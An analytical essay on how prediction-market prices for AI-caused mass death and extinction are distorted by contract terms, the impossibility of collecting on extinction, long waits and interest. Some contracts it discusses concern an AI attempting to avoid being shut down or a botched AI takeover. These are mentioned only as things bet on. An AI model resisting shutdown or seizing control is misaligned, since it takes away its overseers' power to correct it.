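Two contracts on a million deaths before 2040 stood at 25% (scrooge mcduck's) and 10% (Yaqubali's), a week apart. Their terms differ, so the gap may not be an ordinary disagreement. Yaqubali's contract excludes incidents in which the operators knew about the risk and ignored it. scrooge mcduck's includes reckless behaviour by the AI and has no such exclusion for operators. If a company released a system despite warnings and the system then killed a million people, scrooge mcduck's contract would probably resolve YES and Yaqubali's NO. Yaqubali's contract is broader in one respect, because it adds together separate incidents within a year and scrooge mcduck's does not.

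The same exclusion may explain another odd pair of prices. Yaqubali's multiple-choice contract gives 3% for a rogue AI killing a million people before 2030, while Randall's gives 5% for AI killing everyone by the same date. Many people have warned AI companies about extinction, so if it happened, one could argue that the operators had known about the risk and ignored it. Read strictly, Yaqubali's terms might then exclude extinction.

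A contract with a later deadline can have a much lower price if it covers a narrower event. Accrue's *Markets by Daniel Eth* shows a contract at 27% in June 2026 on a botched AI takeover, or an attempt by an AI to avoid being shut down, that kills more than 100 people before 2050. In April 2025, a contract on an AI disaster killing at least 100 people before 2040 was at 78%. The 2040 contract also covers glitches and misfires by systems that aren't trying to take over anything, so the 51-point gap is not an inversion.

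Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100* stood at 38% in September 2025, with 17 traders. It covers the risk that AI causes extinction, or a fate worse than extinction, before 2075. Contracts on extinction alone by 2060 and 2080 were at 12% to 13%. Fates worse than extinction account for part of the difference, but traders are also betting on how experts will judge the risk in hindsight. The creator plans to poll experts in 2100 about what probability would have been reasonable in 2023, so someone who thinks the true risk is 10% could still buy at 38% if they expect the experts to give a higher figure.

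Conditional contracts can mislead in a similar way. The survey lists a price of 32% for human extinction if someone develops superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) by 2030. This is well above every unconditional extinction price in the survey, but it applies only if superintelligence arrives by then. If the chance of that were 25%, this scenario would add 8 percentage points to the overall risk (0.25 × 0.32).

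Sometimes even the creator does not know what the contract covers. A user asked scrooge mcduck whether a pandemic would count if a virology laboratory had used AI to design the pathogen, and scrooge mcduck had not decided. The answer would depend on how direct the staff's blunder was, the laboratory's past safety record, and how much the AI had contributed to making the pathogen infectious and deadly. A pandemic is one of the more plausible ways for AI to kill ten million people, so two traders could agree on every fact about the future and still disagree on the price by several points.

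### Flat but coherent

The extinction prices for 2060 to 2150 break no rule, but they are far from what a constant yearly risk would produce. If the yearly risk stayed at the 0.36% implied by the 12% price for 2060, the price would be about 18% for 2080, 24% for 2100 and 37% for 2150.

The yearly risk also depends on which 2030 contract we use. If we use Randall's, at 5%, the risk is about 1% a year until 2030, 0.26% a year from then until 2060, and almost nothing after that. If we use Yudkowsky's, at 13%, all the risk between early 2025 and 2150 falls in the first five years.

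Prices in Yaqubali's multiple-choice contract follow a different pattern. They climb from 47% for 2075 to 78% for 2100, so 40% of the probability for the whole period falls in its last 25 years. The contract covers a smaller event than extinction, and that event could remain a danger long after people had learned to prevent extinction. But the hazard rate falls from 3.9% a year in the late 2040s to 0.75% between 2050 and 2075, then rises to 3.5%. It is hard to think of a view of AI that would lead someone to expect this. More probably, a few of the eight traders bought answers that looked cheap and never worked out what the prices implied together.

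## How can a bet on extinction pay anyone?

Suppose a YES share costs 13 cents in a contract on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030. Ana puts the risk at 1% and Ben puts it at 50%. If the contract were about rain, Ben would value a YES share at 50 cents and buy as many as he could afford. But this contract pays $1 only if nobody is alive to spend it, so a share held to the end is worth nothing to either of them, however likely they think extinction is.

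A NO share costs 87 cents and pays a dollar if humanity survives, which is also the only outcome in which Ana or Ben could use the money. If they would otherwise have kept the 87 cents until 2030, buying NO leaves them 13 cents better off if humanity survives and no worse off if it doesn't, so even Ben should buy it.

By the same reasoning, people who care only about money they can spend, and who would otherwise save it, should price a YES share in any contract at the probability of the event given that they survive. That probability is almost exactly the chance of rain for a contract on rain in Manhattan, and zero for a contract on extinction.

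Ben may prefer to spend his money while he can. He thinks there is an even chance that a NO share will never do him any good, so he values it at only 50 cents and won't pay 87. He has no reason to buy YES either. With Ana buying NO and nobody buying YES, the price falls to 1%, where she stops. It then reflects the opinion of the most optimistic trader with enough money, and Ben's opinion has no effect on it. On Manifold, where Ben can do little with his mana except bet it, even he has a reason to buy NO.

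YES could still pay in a few odd cases. The Manifold user jack noted that YES holders could collect if everyone had uploaded their minds to computers and the site still existed. A one-in-a-thousand chance of this would add a tenth of a cent to the value of a share that pays $1.

### Working back from the deadline

Ben doesn't have to hold his share to the end. He could buy YES at 13 cents and sell it for more if other people become more worried. His profit then depends on what the next buyer will pay, and that buyer faces the same problem.

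On December 31, 2029, a buyer has nobody left to sell to. If humanity survives the night, the contract resolves NO and the YES share pays nothing. If it doesn't, nobody collects. The share is therefore worth nothing on the last day. On December 30 it is worth whatever it will sell for the next day if people are still alive, which is also nothing, and so on back to the present. If Pₜ is the price on day t and T is the last day, then

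Pₜ = E(Pₜ₊₁ | humanity survives to day t + 1), with P_T = 0

and every price is zero. This way of reasoning is called backward induction. Moving the deadline to 2100 adds 70 years of steps without changing the result. The prices for 2030, 2060 and 2100 would all be zero, which is a coherent ladder, but it would look the same whether the real risk was 1% or 50%.

### Why the prices are not near zero

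Dillard's contract on extinction before 2100 was still at 14% in June 2026, so its traders are evidently not all reasoning this way.

Backward induction works only if every trader follows it and expects everyone else to. Ben can sensibly pay 13 cents if he expects someone to pay 20 next year, even if that person will be making a mistake. Some people, including the economist Tyler Cowen, ask why those who believe in doom don't act on it in the markets, and resale is the best reason to think they could. If the danger is real, evidence should build up before the end and persuade other people. Early buyers can then sell to them while there is still time to enjoy the money.

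The price falls as Ben waits to sell, unless traders come to think the risk is higher. Suppose the price is 13% with five years to go, and traders think the risk of extinction is the same each year, about 2.7%. If their estimate doesn't change, the price will be 10.5% a year later. Traders would have to raise their estimate of the yearly risk by about a quarter, to 3.4%, just to keep the price at 13%, and Ben makes a profit only if they raise it further. He also needs the warning signs to come early. If AI systems seem harmless until shortly before they kill everyone, traders will have no reason to push the price up in time for him to sell.

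Anyone who bought YES on Yudkowsky's contract on September 27, 2023, hoping to sell to later believers, was down by more than a third in early 2025. The price had fallen from 21% to 13%, even though AI systems improved quickly over those months. With a constant yearly risk, humanity's survival to early 2025 would by itself have lowered the price to about 17%, so roughly half of the fall must have come from traders becoming less worried or from new traders arriving.

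A user named Metastable opened a separate contract on whether the price would be above 21% in the third quarter of 2026. Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a page listing Metastable's contracts, showed it at 12% with 21 traders. Whichever side wins can collect, because the contract is settled by another contract's price, years before 2030. But it is a bet on what Manifold's users will think about extinction, so someone who expects extinction could still reasonably bet NO.

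Other traders may not be trying to make a profit. The creator of the contract on how humanity might avoid doom until 2060 wrote on Manifold that questions like it mainly show the opinions of people willing to lock up their mana indefinitely and of people "trading on other people's opinions in the short-term". The commenter on Kendiukhov's list compared such contracts to polls because traders cannot benefit when YES wins.

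Users also discuss the prices as if they were beliefs. When someone objected to a 14% chance of extinction before 2030, jack defended it with a chain of forecasts from Metaculus:

- a 50% chance of weak general AI by the beginning of 2027
- a 48% chance of superintelligence within three years of that
- a 50% chance that the outcome is bad
- a 75% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one happens, kills at least 95% of people
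- a 40% chance that humanity dies out after such a loss

The probabilities of the steps multiply to 3.6%, but jack thought the true figure was much higher because the steps are correlated. This argument leaves out what a YES share will pay and who will buy it later, although jack knew the incentives were poor.

Using a contract this way costs little with play money. A person who loses 13 mana has lost the equivalent of about 13 cents, and may accept that loss to have their opinion counted. The price also stays up because many users may never have worked backward from the deadline, and the few who have would need to keep buying NO, and wait years for the payout, to bring it down.

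I think most of these prices are better described as opinion polls. Resale gives traders some reason to respond to news, but they are predicting one another's opinions. Even the comparison with a poll is generous, because a pollster, unlike a market, tries to choose a representative sample and counts each answer once.

### Yudkowsky's cancelled contract

Yudkowsky's contract is designed to remove the advantage of betting NO. It resolves N/A in 2027, apparently at the very start of the year, so betting that humanity survives brings no sure profit. Someone who buys NO at 87 and holds it until then gets only 87 back.

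Until then, traders' gains and losses count towards their balance. Someone who buys YES at 13 and sells at 20 can use the profit for other bets before Manifold takes it back. Suppose a trader gained 100 mana in early 2025 and put it into bets that returned 10% a year. At the start of 2027 they would have to give up the 100 mana but could keep the roughly 20 they had earned with it. A trader who lost 100 mana would get it back, missing out only on the 20 or so they could have earned with it.

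The contract rewards people for predicting changes in the price. A commenter on Manifold called the design "a fantastic idea" that still needed work. They liked that it would reward or punish people as the situation with AI developed, and expected it to improve as more users built track records.

The weakness is that nothing fixes the final price. In an ordinary contract, backward induction starts from a final price of zero and lowers every earlier price too. Here the site would return the same stakes whether the last day's price was 2% or 60%, so any price can persist if traders expect it to be the same tomorrow. The reward for being right also shrinks as cancellation approaches, because traders have less time to use a profit, and even a foolish bet loses no money if it is placed on the last day.

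This design probably explains part of the gap between Yudkowsky's 13% and Randall's 5% in early 2025. If Randall's contract had stood at 13%, a sceptic could have bought NO at 87 and received 100 in 2030, a gain of 15%. Sceptics therefore have more incentive to keep the price down in Randall's contract than in Yudkowsky's, where they have almost none.

The difference in audience could explain why Yudkowsky's price is higher, but it probably couldn't sustain the gap for long by itself. If his contract paid out normally, sceptics from anywhere on the site could profit by betting against his followers, but the cancellation removes that incentive.

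This explanation doesn't fully account for the contracts for 2060 to 2150, which were priced about as high as Yudkowsky's even though NO can pay in all of them. Their NO holders have to wait decades, which may discourage traders almost as much as never being paid. Randall's contract is unusual because its NO shares can pay and its deadline is close enough for traders to care.

### Letting survivors judge

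Another way around the problem is to ask only questions that survivors can answer. The contract on how humanity avoided doom until 2060 lists possible explanations, such as a worldwide slowdown in AI development or a disaster that turned governments against AI. The trades matter only if people survive, because otherwise there is nothing to explain.

The market drew 56 traders before it was temporarily cancelled on January 28. If it reopens in 2060 as planned, experts will grade each answer from 0% to 100%. One commenter complained that in practice this meant bad answers had no consequences. The creator called it "a weird experiment" and wasn't sure it had generated much insight. Even if it works, it can only show why people expect humanity to survive. Its prices would look the same whether traders thought survival was 20% or 99% likely.

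Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100* comes closer to measuring the size of the risk, because it resolves according to what experts in 2100 think the right probability would have been in 2023. Holders of either share can collect if they or their heirs are alive then, though Randall asked what would happen if the market's creator had died.

However, the survivors' answer is likely to be too low. Suppose that in 2023 it was equally likely that AI was very dangerous, with a 50% chance of causing extinction, or fairly safe, with a 1% chance. The right estimate was 25.5%. Humanity is more likely to reach 2100 if AI was fairly safe, so AI was very dangerous in only about a third of the futures with survivors. If the experts in each of those futures find out how dangerous AI was and answer with that figure, their average answer will be about 17%. Experts could avoid this by estimating the risk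 from what people knew in 2023, but they would have to set aside the fact that they are alive.

### When the sceptic pays first

In his private bets with people who fear AI, Caplan, the sceptic, pays at the start. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the terms of the 2017 bet. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, due before February 1, 2017. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the surface of the Earth then. He also wins if someone deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world, though he would have trouble collecting the money in that case.

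Yudkowsky can enjoy his $100 even if he is right about the end of the world, which a buyer of YES cannot. The terms also imply a break-even probability. Let q be the chance that the world ends and r the yearly interest rate above inflation. Yudkowsky receives $100 now and expects to repay $200 × (1 − q) about 13 years later. The two are worth the same today if

100 = 200 × (1 − q) / (1 + r)^13

so q = 1 − (1 + r)^13 / 2. At 2% interest this is about 35%, and at 4% about 17%. Someone who thinks the end is more likely than that should want Yudkowsky's side, and someone who thinks it less likely should want Caplan's.

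The 2026 bet with Colburn has the same two-to-one terms but lasts less than four years, which makes it much worse for the person who fears doom.

| Bet | Length | Sceptic's yearly return above inflation if the world survives | Break-even chance at 2% interest | Break-even chance at 4% interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | about 13 years | 5.5% | 35% | 17% |
| Caplan and Colburn, 2026 | just under 4 years | over 19% | about 46% | about 42% |

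These figures assume that both people would otherwise spend the money when they have it, but Caplan compares betting with saving. He describes the 2017 bet as mainly a bet that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates will stay below 5.5% a year, the rate at which savings would double over the term of the bet. If the world ends, he loses the $100 whether he bet it or put it in a bank, so the chance of that hardly affects his choice. He says he would have offered the same odds on the world ending from any cause.

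Yudkowsky gains from the bet only if he spends the $100 on something he values before extinction. If he saves it at 2% interest, he can only lose, because he will have about $129 in 2030 and owe $200.

It would be difficult to turn bets like these into a market. Caplan has to trust the other person to repay him years later, but an exchange with thousands of customers would normally require them to deposit the money first. Someone who must deposit $200 to receive $100 has less to spend before extinction than if they hadn't bet. Without a deposit, the terms would depend on how creditworthy each person was as well as on how worried they were.

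Taking the bet also doesn't show exactly what someone believes. Yudkowsky insisted that Caplan's announcement say that Yudkowsky was trying to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning abilities" to save the world. In a comment on the original Econlib announcement (2017), a commenter who was apparently Yudkowsky warned that the bet did not necessarily reflect "a strong epistemic stance" and said he had chosen 2030 because it seemed the most he could reasonably ask for.

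Caplan argues that people who took doom seriously would go further and borrow heavily to enjoy their final years, and says he has never met one who claims to do so. This is a fair challenge to somebody nearly certain of extinction before 2030, but less so to somebody who thinks it is 10% likely. Suppose they can borrow for four years at 10% a year above inflation and, leaving extinction aside, discount future money at 2% a year above inflation. Borrowing is then worthwhile only if they put the chance of extinction before repayment above 26%. Even then, a person who hopes to prevent extinction may care more about being able to work in 2030 than about spending more in 2027.

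### Shelters and near misses

The economist Robin Hanson has suggested using tickets to refuges, shelters where people could survive a disaster. A ticket is most valuable in a disaster that makes money worthless. Ticket prices would rise if people became more afraid of such a disaster.

Turning that price into a probability would require knowing how much people value a place in the shelter. A price of $1,000 could mean a 2% chance of needing a place worth $50,000, or a 0.5% chance of needing one worth $200,000. Comparing tickets for different years would help. If people valued a place equally in both years, and a ticket for 2030 cost twice as much as one for 2035, they would think a disaster twice as likely in 2030.

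Refuge tickets are a poor measure of AI extinction risk, though, because their prices would reflect fear of disasters that leave some people alive. A ticket is worth buying only if the people inside the refuge might survive, and under the definition in Manifold's contract on extinction from any cause, the contract resolves NO if even one person survives. An AI that could find and kill everyone else might well be able to get into a refuge too.

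Stuart Armstrong's *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* raises a more general objection, which would apply even if every winner could collect. People who overestimate the risk of a catastrophe gradually lose money as long as it doesn't happen, while people who underestimate the risk lose nothing until it does. Suppose the true risk is 2% a year and a trader bets as if it were 1%. There is a 55% chance that nothing happens in 30 years, in which case the trader will look like a better forecaster than someone who had the risk right.

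Armstrong therefore suggests betting on near misses, such as a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, a conventional war between nuclear powers, or accidents in nuclear plants and biology laboratories. These happen repeatedly and people survive them, so overconfident traders lose money too.

It is hard to infer the risk of extinction from the number of near misses. Two people might agree that there will be 50 serious AI incidents by 2040 but disagree about how likely each one is to end in extinction. If the chance is one in a hundred, the total risk is 39%. If it is one in ten thousand, the total is 0.5%. A market on incidents could settle how many occur without resolving this disagreement.

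The death-toll series by scrooge mcduck might help to estimate the chance of extinction. The price for 2040 was 16% for at least 100 million deaths and 7% for at least a billion. If the price kept falling at that rate as the death toll rose, the chance of eight billion deaths would be about 3%. At the average rate across the whole series, it would be about 5%.

Both extrapolations assume that killing everyone is the next step after killing a billion people. Yudkowsky apparently disagrees, since he expects an AI that kills half a billion people to kill everyone. In the same comment on Manifold, he suggested that if AI did kill half a billion people and leave the site running, the most likely cause would be someone creating a pandemic using an AI that was not superintelligent. If so, traders would be pricing the risk that people misuse a fairly limited AI, which has little to do with whether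 a superintelligent one would kill everyone.

Contracts on at least a billion deaths still have part of this problem, because extinction would also make YES correct but leave nobody to collect. If the chance of at least a billion deaths is 17%, including a 10% chance of extinction, a trader who ignores extinction would price the contract at around 7% or 8%. A low price could therefore mean either that a billion deaths are unlikely or that most of the risk is extinction.

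Some people who worry about AI would rather bet on policies that might prevent extinction, such as a moratorium on data centers, because they are more likely to be alive to collect if they win. But this distorts the market price. Suppose a moratorium has a 20% chance of passing, and humanity has a 90% chance of survival with it and 50% without it. By the rule for people who save their money, a YES share is worth the moratorium's probability given survival, which is about 31 cents. If everyone thought this way, the price would be 11 points above the moratorium's actual chance of passing.

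### Interest rates

Someone who expects the world to end soon has less reason to save for old age. If enough people felt that way, borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates to attract lenders. Bond markets might therefore reveal a fear of extinction without anyone having to collect a payout afterwards.

In their January 2023 post *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that short timelines to transformative AI (AI that drastically changes the economy or the human condition) should raise real interest rates whether it goes well or badly. The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that market prices already reflect what people know. If people expect transformative AI to go badly, they will want to spend what they have now, as Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) summarizes the argument. If they expect it to go well, they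 will want to borrow against their much greater future wealth.

Real interest rates for borrowing over 30 to 50 years were low, so Chow and colleagues conclude that either transformative AI is unlikely to arrive in that time, or investors are badly underestimating how soon it will come.

Each percentage point of yearly extinction risk, by itself, adds about one point to the interest rate. If there is a 1% chance that a saver will not be alive to spend a dollar next year, the dollar has to grow to 1/0.99, or about $1.01, to make up for it. Yudkowsky's 13%, averaged over the life of a 30-year bond, would add just under half a point a year, and a 50% chance of extinction over the same period would add about 2.3 points. Low rates are good evidence against widespread fear of near-certain extinction, but a risk of the size Manifold shows would be easy to miss among everything else that affects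 bond prices.

The argument also requires people to change how much they save, so Caplan's complaint that believers in doom don't borrow heavily is a problem for it. If even the most worried people keep saving as before, perhaps because they can only plan for a future in which they survive, their fears will not show up in interest rates.

Economists also disagree about whether interest rates would rise or fall if AI goes well. In a model by Maresca (2025), an economist at New York University, expectations of transformative AI push rates up well before any breakthrough, because households compete to build up wealth beforehand. In his later model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), yearly growth rises from 2% to 11%, but the interest rate on safe assets falls to near zero, and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to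 over 20%. He advises caution about treating long-term bond yields as a sign of what markets expect from AI.

Actual yields have moved in the direction his later model implies. Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2026) covers 30 major model releases from four leading laboratories between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields on US government bonds, including inflation-protected ones, fell around the releases and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that were good news about the pace of AI progress, as measured by a crowdsourced forecast.

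Some researchers take the fall in yields as a sign that investors may be taking transformative AI seriously. But if investors had mainly become more afraid of extinction, yields should have risen. Some investors may have become more afraid while a stronger effect pushed yields down, but we can't separate the two effects from the overall change in yields.

Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields move in opposite directions after releases of open models, which anyone can download and run, and closed models. If investors simply became more afraid of extinction whenever AI became more capable, yields should move the same way after both kinds of release.

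## How does a long wait distort a price?

Ana puts the risk of extinction at 1%, so she expects her NO shares to pay. But if the deadline is 2100, she has to wait more than 70 years for her dollar. The return her money could have earned elsewhere is its opportunity cost. This cost affects long-dated contracts on any subject, and it is easiest to calculate when a winning YES share is sure to pay.

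### The no-trade band

Say it is January 2027 and Ana can earn 4% a year elsewhere. If she can earn r a year and has to wait T years, a dollar at the deadline is worth d today, where

d = (1 + r)^(−T)

For the 2030 deadline, three years away, d is about 89 cents. For 2100 it is less than 6 cents.

If Ana thinks the event has probability q, a YES share is worth qd to her today. She buys YES only if the price p is below that. A NO share is worth (1 − q)d and costs 1 − p, so she buys NO only if p is above 1 − (1 − q)d. She has no reason to trade while

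qd ≤ p ≤ 1 − (1 − q)d

This range is the no-trade band. Its width is 1 − d whatever she believes, so it depends only on how long the wait is and what her money could earn in the meantime.

| Deadline | Years to wait | Value today of a dollar at the deadline | Prices at which Ana (1%) does not trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 3 | 88.9 cents | 0.9% to 12% |
| 2060 | 33 | 27.4 cents | 0.3% to 73% |
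| 2100 | 73 | 5.7 cents | 0.06% to 94% |
| 2150 | 123 | 0.8 cents | 0.008% to 99% |

Ana's beliefs hardly matter for the distant deadlines. If she put the risk before 2100 at 20% instead of 1%, her band would run from 1.1% to 95%. Someone certain of the event would pay at most 5.7 cents for a YES share, as would someone certain it won't happen for a NO share. So at any price between about 6% and 94%, nobody who can earn 4% elsewhere and plans to hold to the end should trade.

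The bands for 2030 and 2100 overlap, so either price can be the higher one. Ana would leave 2030 at 5% and 2100 at 10%, but she would also leave them if they were swapped, which is an inversion. She has no reason to correct either price by itself, though a trade across both deadlines needs a separate calculation.

She could also sell early. If she buys NO at 88 cents, it has to be worth 91.5 cents a year later to match her 4%, so the YES price has to fall from 12% to 8.5%. If nothing happens, the YES price in the 2030 contract will fall as the deadline approaches. The 2100 deadline won't have that effect for decades, so with that contract she would be relying on other traders to change their minds.

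Traders on Manifold have accepted returns far below 4% a year. When Dillard's contract for 2100 was at 14% in June 2026, a NO share cost 86 cents, and holding it to the end would earn about 0.2% a year. A NO share in Randall's contract for 2030, which was at 5% in early 2025, would earn about 1% a year. Some of these traders presumably planned to sell early, and others probably never calculated the return.

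Nobody can withdraw mana, so a trader who locks it away gives up the profit on other bets rather than bank interest. That profit can be large for good traders. One user says the site's top predictors tend to double their mana every few months. Even at a more modest return of 50% a year, a trader who shares Ana's 1% belief would ignore the 2030 contract at any price from 0.3% to 71%. The best forecasters therefore have the strongest reason to avoid distant contracts, which leaves the price to traders who have no better use for their mana.

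### Why low prices drift upwards

When the YES price is low, a long wait distorts it partly by deterring more NO buyers than YES buyers. At a YES price of 12%, a NO share ties up 88 cents and a YES share only 12. Over three years at 4% a year, the 88 cents would have earned 11 cents elsewhere, and the 12 cents would have earned 1.5 cents.

Antweiler's *Long-Term Prediction Markets* says that opportunity cost reduces liquidity by keeping some people out of the market. It also biases the price, because the two sides have different amounts of money at risk. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening. If YES costs 18 cents, a buyer can expect to gain 11%. If YES costs 22 cents, someone who buys NO for 78 cents can expect to gain only 2.6%. When traders must wait a year and could earn 4% elsewhere, they have reason to correct only the price that is too low.

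Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, derive the same band by fixing the price and asking which beliefs keep a trader out. If the price is 12%, the wait is three years, and money earns 4% a year elsewhere, traders stay out when they believe the probability is between 1% and 13.5%. That range extends 11 points below the price but only 1.5 points above it, so it usually excludes more people who would have bought NO than people who would have bought YES. This raises low prices, and by the same argument it lowers high ones.

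Their model includes another pull towards 50%, which occurs even without a wait. $100 buys 1,000 YES shares at 10 cents but only 111 NO shares at 90 cents. If everyone has the same budget and stakes all of it, the price therefore settles at the share of traders who think the event is more likely than the price implies. In a crowd where 90 people put the risk at 1% and ten put it at 50%, the price is 10%, although the median belief is 1% and the average is 5.9%. Adding a three-year wait at 4% a year raises the price to 12%, because the 90 sceptics won't pay more than 88 cents for NO.

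With a deadline of 2100, the same crowd has no single equilibrium price. The ten worried traders won't pay more than 2.9 cents for YES, and the sceptics won't buy NO until the YES price passes 94 cents. Any price in between can last, and the market price will probably be one that somebody set for another reason.

### Longer waits on Intrade

Page and Clemen tested their argument on Intrade, an exchange where people bet real money on sport, politics and other events. They used 512,612 trades from 1,787 markets that opened between 2002 and 2007, and compared prices with how often the events happened. If prices are well calibrated, events priced at 20% happen 20% of the time.

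Events priced at 20% happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80% happened 87.4% of the time. Bettors pay too much for unlikely outcomes and too little for likely ones, a pattern called the favourite-longshot bias, or longshot bias. It was stronger in political markets, where events priced at 20% happened only 10.9% of the time. Page and Clemen don't know why, but they suggest more people may be trying to manipulate political prices.

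The bias grew with the wait. Prices were reasonably well calibrated close to the deadline but less so when more than 100 days remained. Events also become easier to predict as they approach, but that alone shouldn't produce this bias, because someone who knows little about events can still give probabilities that are right on average.

Page and Clemen also checked whether a trader could have profited from the bias by buying every contract priced above 50% and selling every one below, using markets from the later half of their data. The average return was 9.55% before accounting for the wait. For a trader who discounts future money at 25% a year, the profit disappears. The bias appeared on Intrade even though it paid interest on balances above $20,000, perhaps because its best traders could earn more by betting repeatedly on events that were about to be decided.

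Under the model, nobody should trade above 95% or below 5% when the interest rate is 5% and the contract has a year or more to run, but people on Intrade did. Page and Clemen suggest that some traders enjoy gambling, while others may want to use the price to send a signal to the public. Both motives are easy to imagine among people trading a contract on AI extinction.

The longest market in the data lasted 649 days. It is reasonable to infer that prices for 2100 have the same bias, but no one has been able to check prices against outcomes over such a long period.

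### A simulated market

Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, tried to isolate the effect of the wait by simulating markets in which nothing else changed. Each market had ten traders, all run on OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2, with $10,000 apiece. The event had a true probability of either 5% or 95%. The traders did not know which, but each saw 200 random draws made with that probability, enough to estimate it fairly well.

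They traded for ten rounds and then invested their remaining cash. In some markets the event was four days away, so outside investments earned almost nothing. In others it was two years away, and the traders could earn a safe 8% over the period or an expected 20% with some risk. Half of the markets also paid traders interest at the safe rate on the value of their shares. Maresca ran 100 markets of each kind.

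| | Four days | Two years | Two years with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the final price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of traders' wealth in the market | 75% | 17% | 62% |

The longer wait added 0.72 percentage points to the average error, and paying traders interest removed about 83% of that increase. The effect on participation was much larger. Without interest, traders facing a two-year wait kept most of their money out of the market.

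An extension of Antweiler's model had predicted a bias of about six points, with an event of 5% probability trading at about 11.5%. The no-trade band gives a similar limit: with two years to wait at 4% annual interest, a trader who correctly believes the probability is 5% has no reason to buy NO until the price passes 12%. The simulated prices stayed well inside that limit. A wide band leaves room for a price to be wrong, but a few traders with good information may still keep it close to the right value. Even the 0.72-point increase depends on using the price of the last trade. When measured by the midpoint between the best offers to buy and to sell, the increase was 0.40 points and could have been due to chance.

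A simulation like this has a big advantage over Intrade's records because Maresca knows the true probability and can give traders the same information whatever the wait. The difference between the two kinds of market must therefore come from the wait itself. But people may not behave the same way as the simulated traders, which were copies of one model instructed to maximize their wealth. Some people bet for fun or to make a point. Maresca also left out cautious traders after they rarely bet in trial runs. A long wait would presumably deter cautious traders most, so leaving them out may have made the effect on prices look smaller.

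Two years is a short wait compared with the 73 years until 2100. At 4% a year, a dollar grows to $1.08 in two years and to about $17.50 in 73. A sceptic might give up 8 cents of interest to make an interesting bet, but would find it harder to give up $16.50. All ten rounds of trading also took place before the wait began, so the simulation doesn't show how a price behaves when people can trade for decades, lose interest or leave the site.

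### The return of Jesus

In early 2025, Polymarket opened a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return by the end of that year. Within three days people had bet more than $100,000 on it. The price reached 5% and then settled at about 3%.

Very few Polymarket users can have thought the chance was 3%. But anyone who wanted to push the price down to 1% would have had to lock up over $1 million until the end of the year to make about $13,000. Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government, paid about 4% a year. At that rate, with nine months to wait, the no-trade band for someone who gives the event no chance runs from zero to 2.9%, and the price was almost exactly at the top of that band.

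That explains why sceptics left the price alone, but not why anyone bought YES. A few buyers may have been believers or people who found it funny. Others may have expected that NO holders might need their cash later in the year, to bet on an election or a new pope, and would pay extra to get out. If enough of them did, the YES price would rise and early buyers could sell at a profit.

Something similar had happened a few months earlier. In late October 2024, a YES share on Kamala Harris winning Kentucky, a safely Republican state, cost about 0.3 cents. On election day it cost about 1.5 cents, as NO holders sold their shares to bet on closer races. Her chances hadn't improved, but anyone who bought in October and sold that day got back five times what they paid.

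A leading Manifold trader who said he knew the largest buyers of YES in the Jesus contract confirmed that this was part of their reasoning. The other part was that Polymarket pays people who keep offers open, and when a price is below 10%, they earn this reward only if they offer both to buy and to sell. Some of the demand for YES was therefore a side effect of the reward.

So a price of 3% on a contract with nine months to run can mean that traders think the event is impossible but want their money back sooner. By the same calculation, a contract on extinction in 2100 could trade at any price up to 94% even if traders thought extinction was impossible.

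### Cheap contracts near the deadline

Some of the overpricing of unlikely events has nothing to do with waiting. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) examined 46,282 Kalshi contracts, using only prices from the last ten days before each market closed, when opportunity cost is negligible. People who bought contracts for 10 cents or less still lost over 60% of their money on average, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit.

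A small error in a low price can cause a large percentage loss. If a contract costs 5 cents and wins 3% of the time, its buyers lose 40% of what they spend on average, although the price is only two points too high. Part of the loss may come from Kalshi's minimum price of one cent, since a contract with almost no chance of winning can't trade for less.

Bürgi and colleagues can reproduce the pattern with a model in which traders disagree moderately and slightly overestimate small probabilities. More trading doesn't seem to remove the bias, which appears in Kalshi's busiest markets as well as its quietest. But earlier research on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange run by a university, found no such bias.

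A contract on extinction before 2030 would probably have the same error if its deadline were next week. The Kalshi figures don't provide a correction for it, because they come from events that happen often enough to count, such as price changes and award winners. Based on those figures, though, a price of 2% or 3% seems to be weak evidence that anyone has good reason to believe the risk is that high.

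### Interest and loans

Antweiler's remedy is for the exchange to invest its traders' cash in a mixed portfolio, so that money in a bet keeps earning. The two largest exchanges take the simpler approach of paying interest on open positions. Kalshi began in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025. As of February 2026, according to Maresca, Kalshi paid 3.25% a year and Polymarket 4%.

Polymarket says it pays the 4% to keep long-term prices accurate. It checks the value of each position at a random moment every hour, pays out daily from its own treasury, and reserves the right to change the rate or limit the total. Only certain contracts qualify. blocmates' *Polymarket Introduces 4% Annualized Yield for Long-Term Market Positions* reported that the first ones included contracts on the 2028 American presidential election and on who would lead countries such as Russia and China.

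Interest at rate i reduces the cost of waiting to roughly the difference between i and r, the rate the trader could earn elsewhere. The band then follows from the same formulas, with d = ((1 + i) / (1 + r))^T. If Ana could earn 4% elsewhere and a site paid her 3.25%, her band for 2030 would shrink from 0.9–12% to about 1–3%. Her band for 2100 would still run from 0.6% to 42%, because the gap of three-quarters of a percentage point compounds over 73 years. If she would otherwise own shares earning 10% a year, interest would barely change her band for 2100. She would also have to trust the site to keep paying interest until 2100, and Polymarket can change its rate at will.

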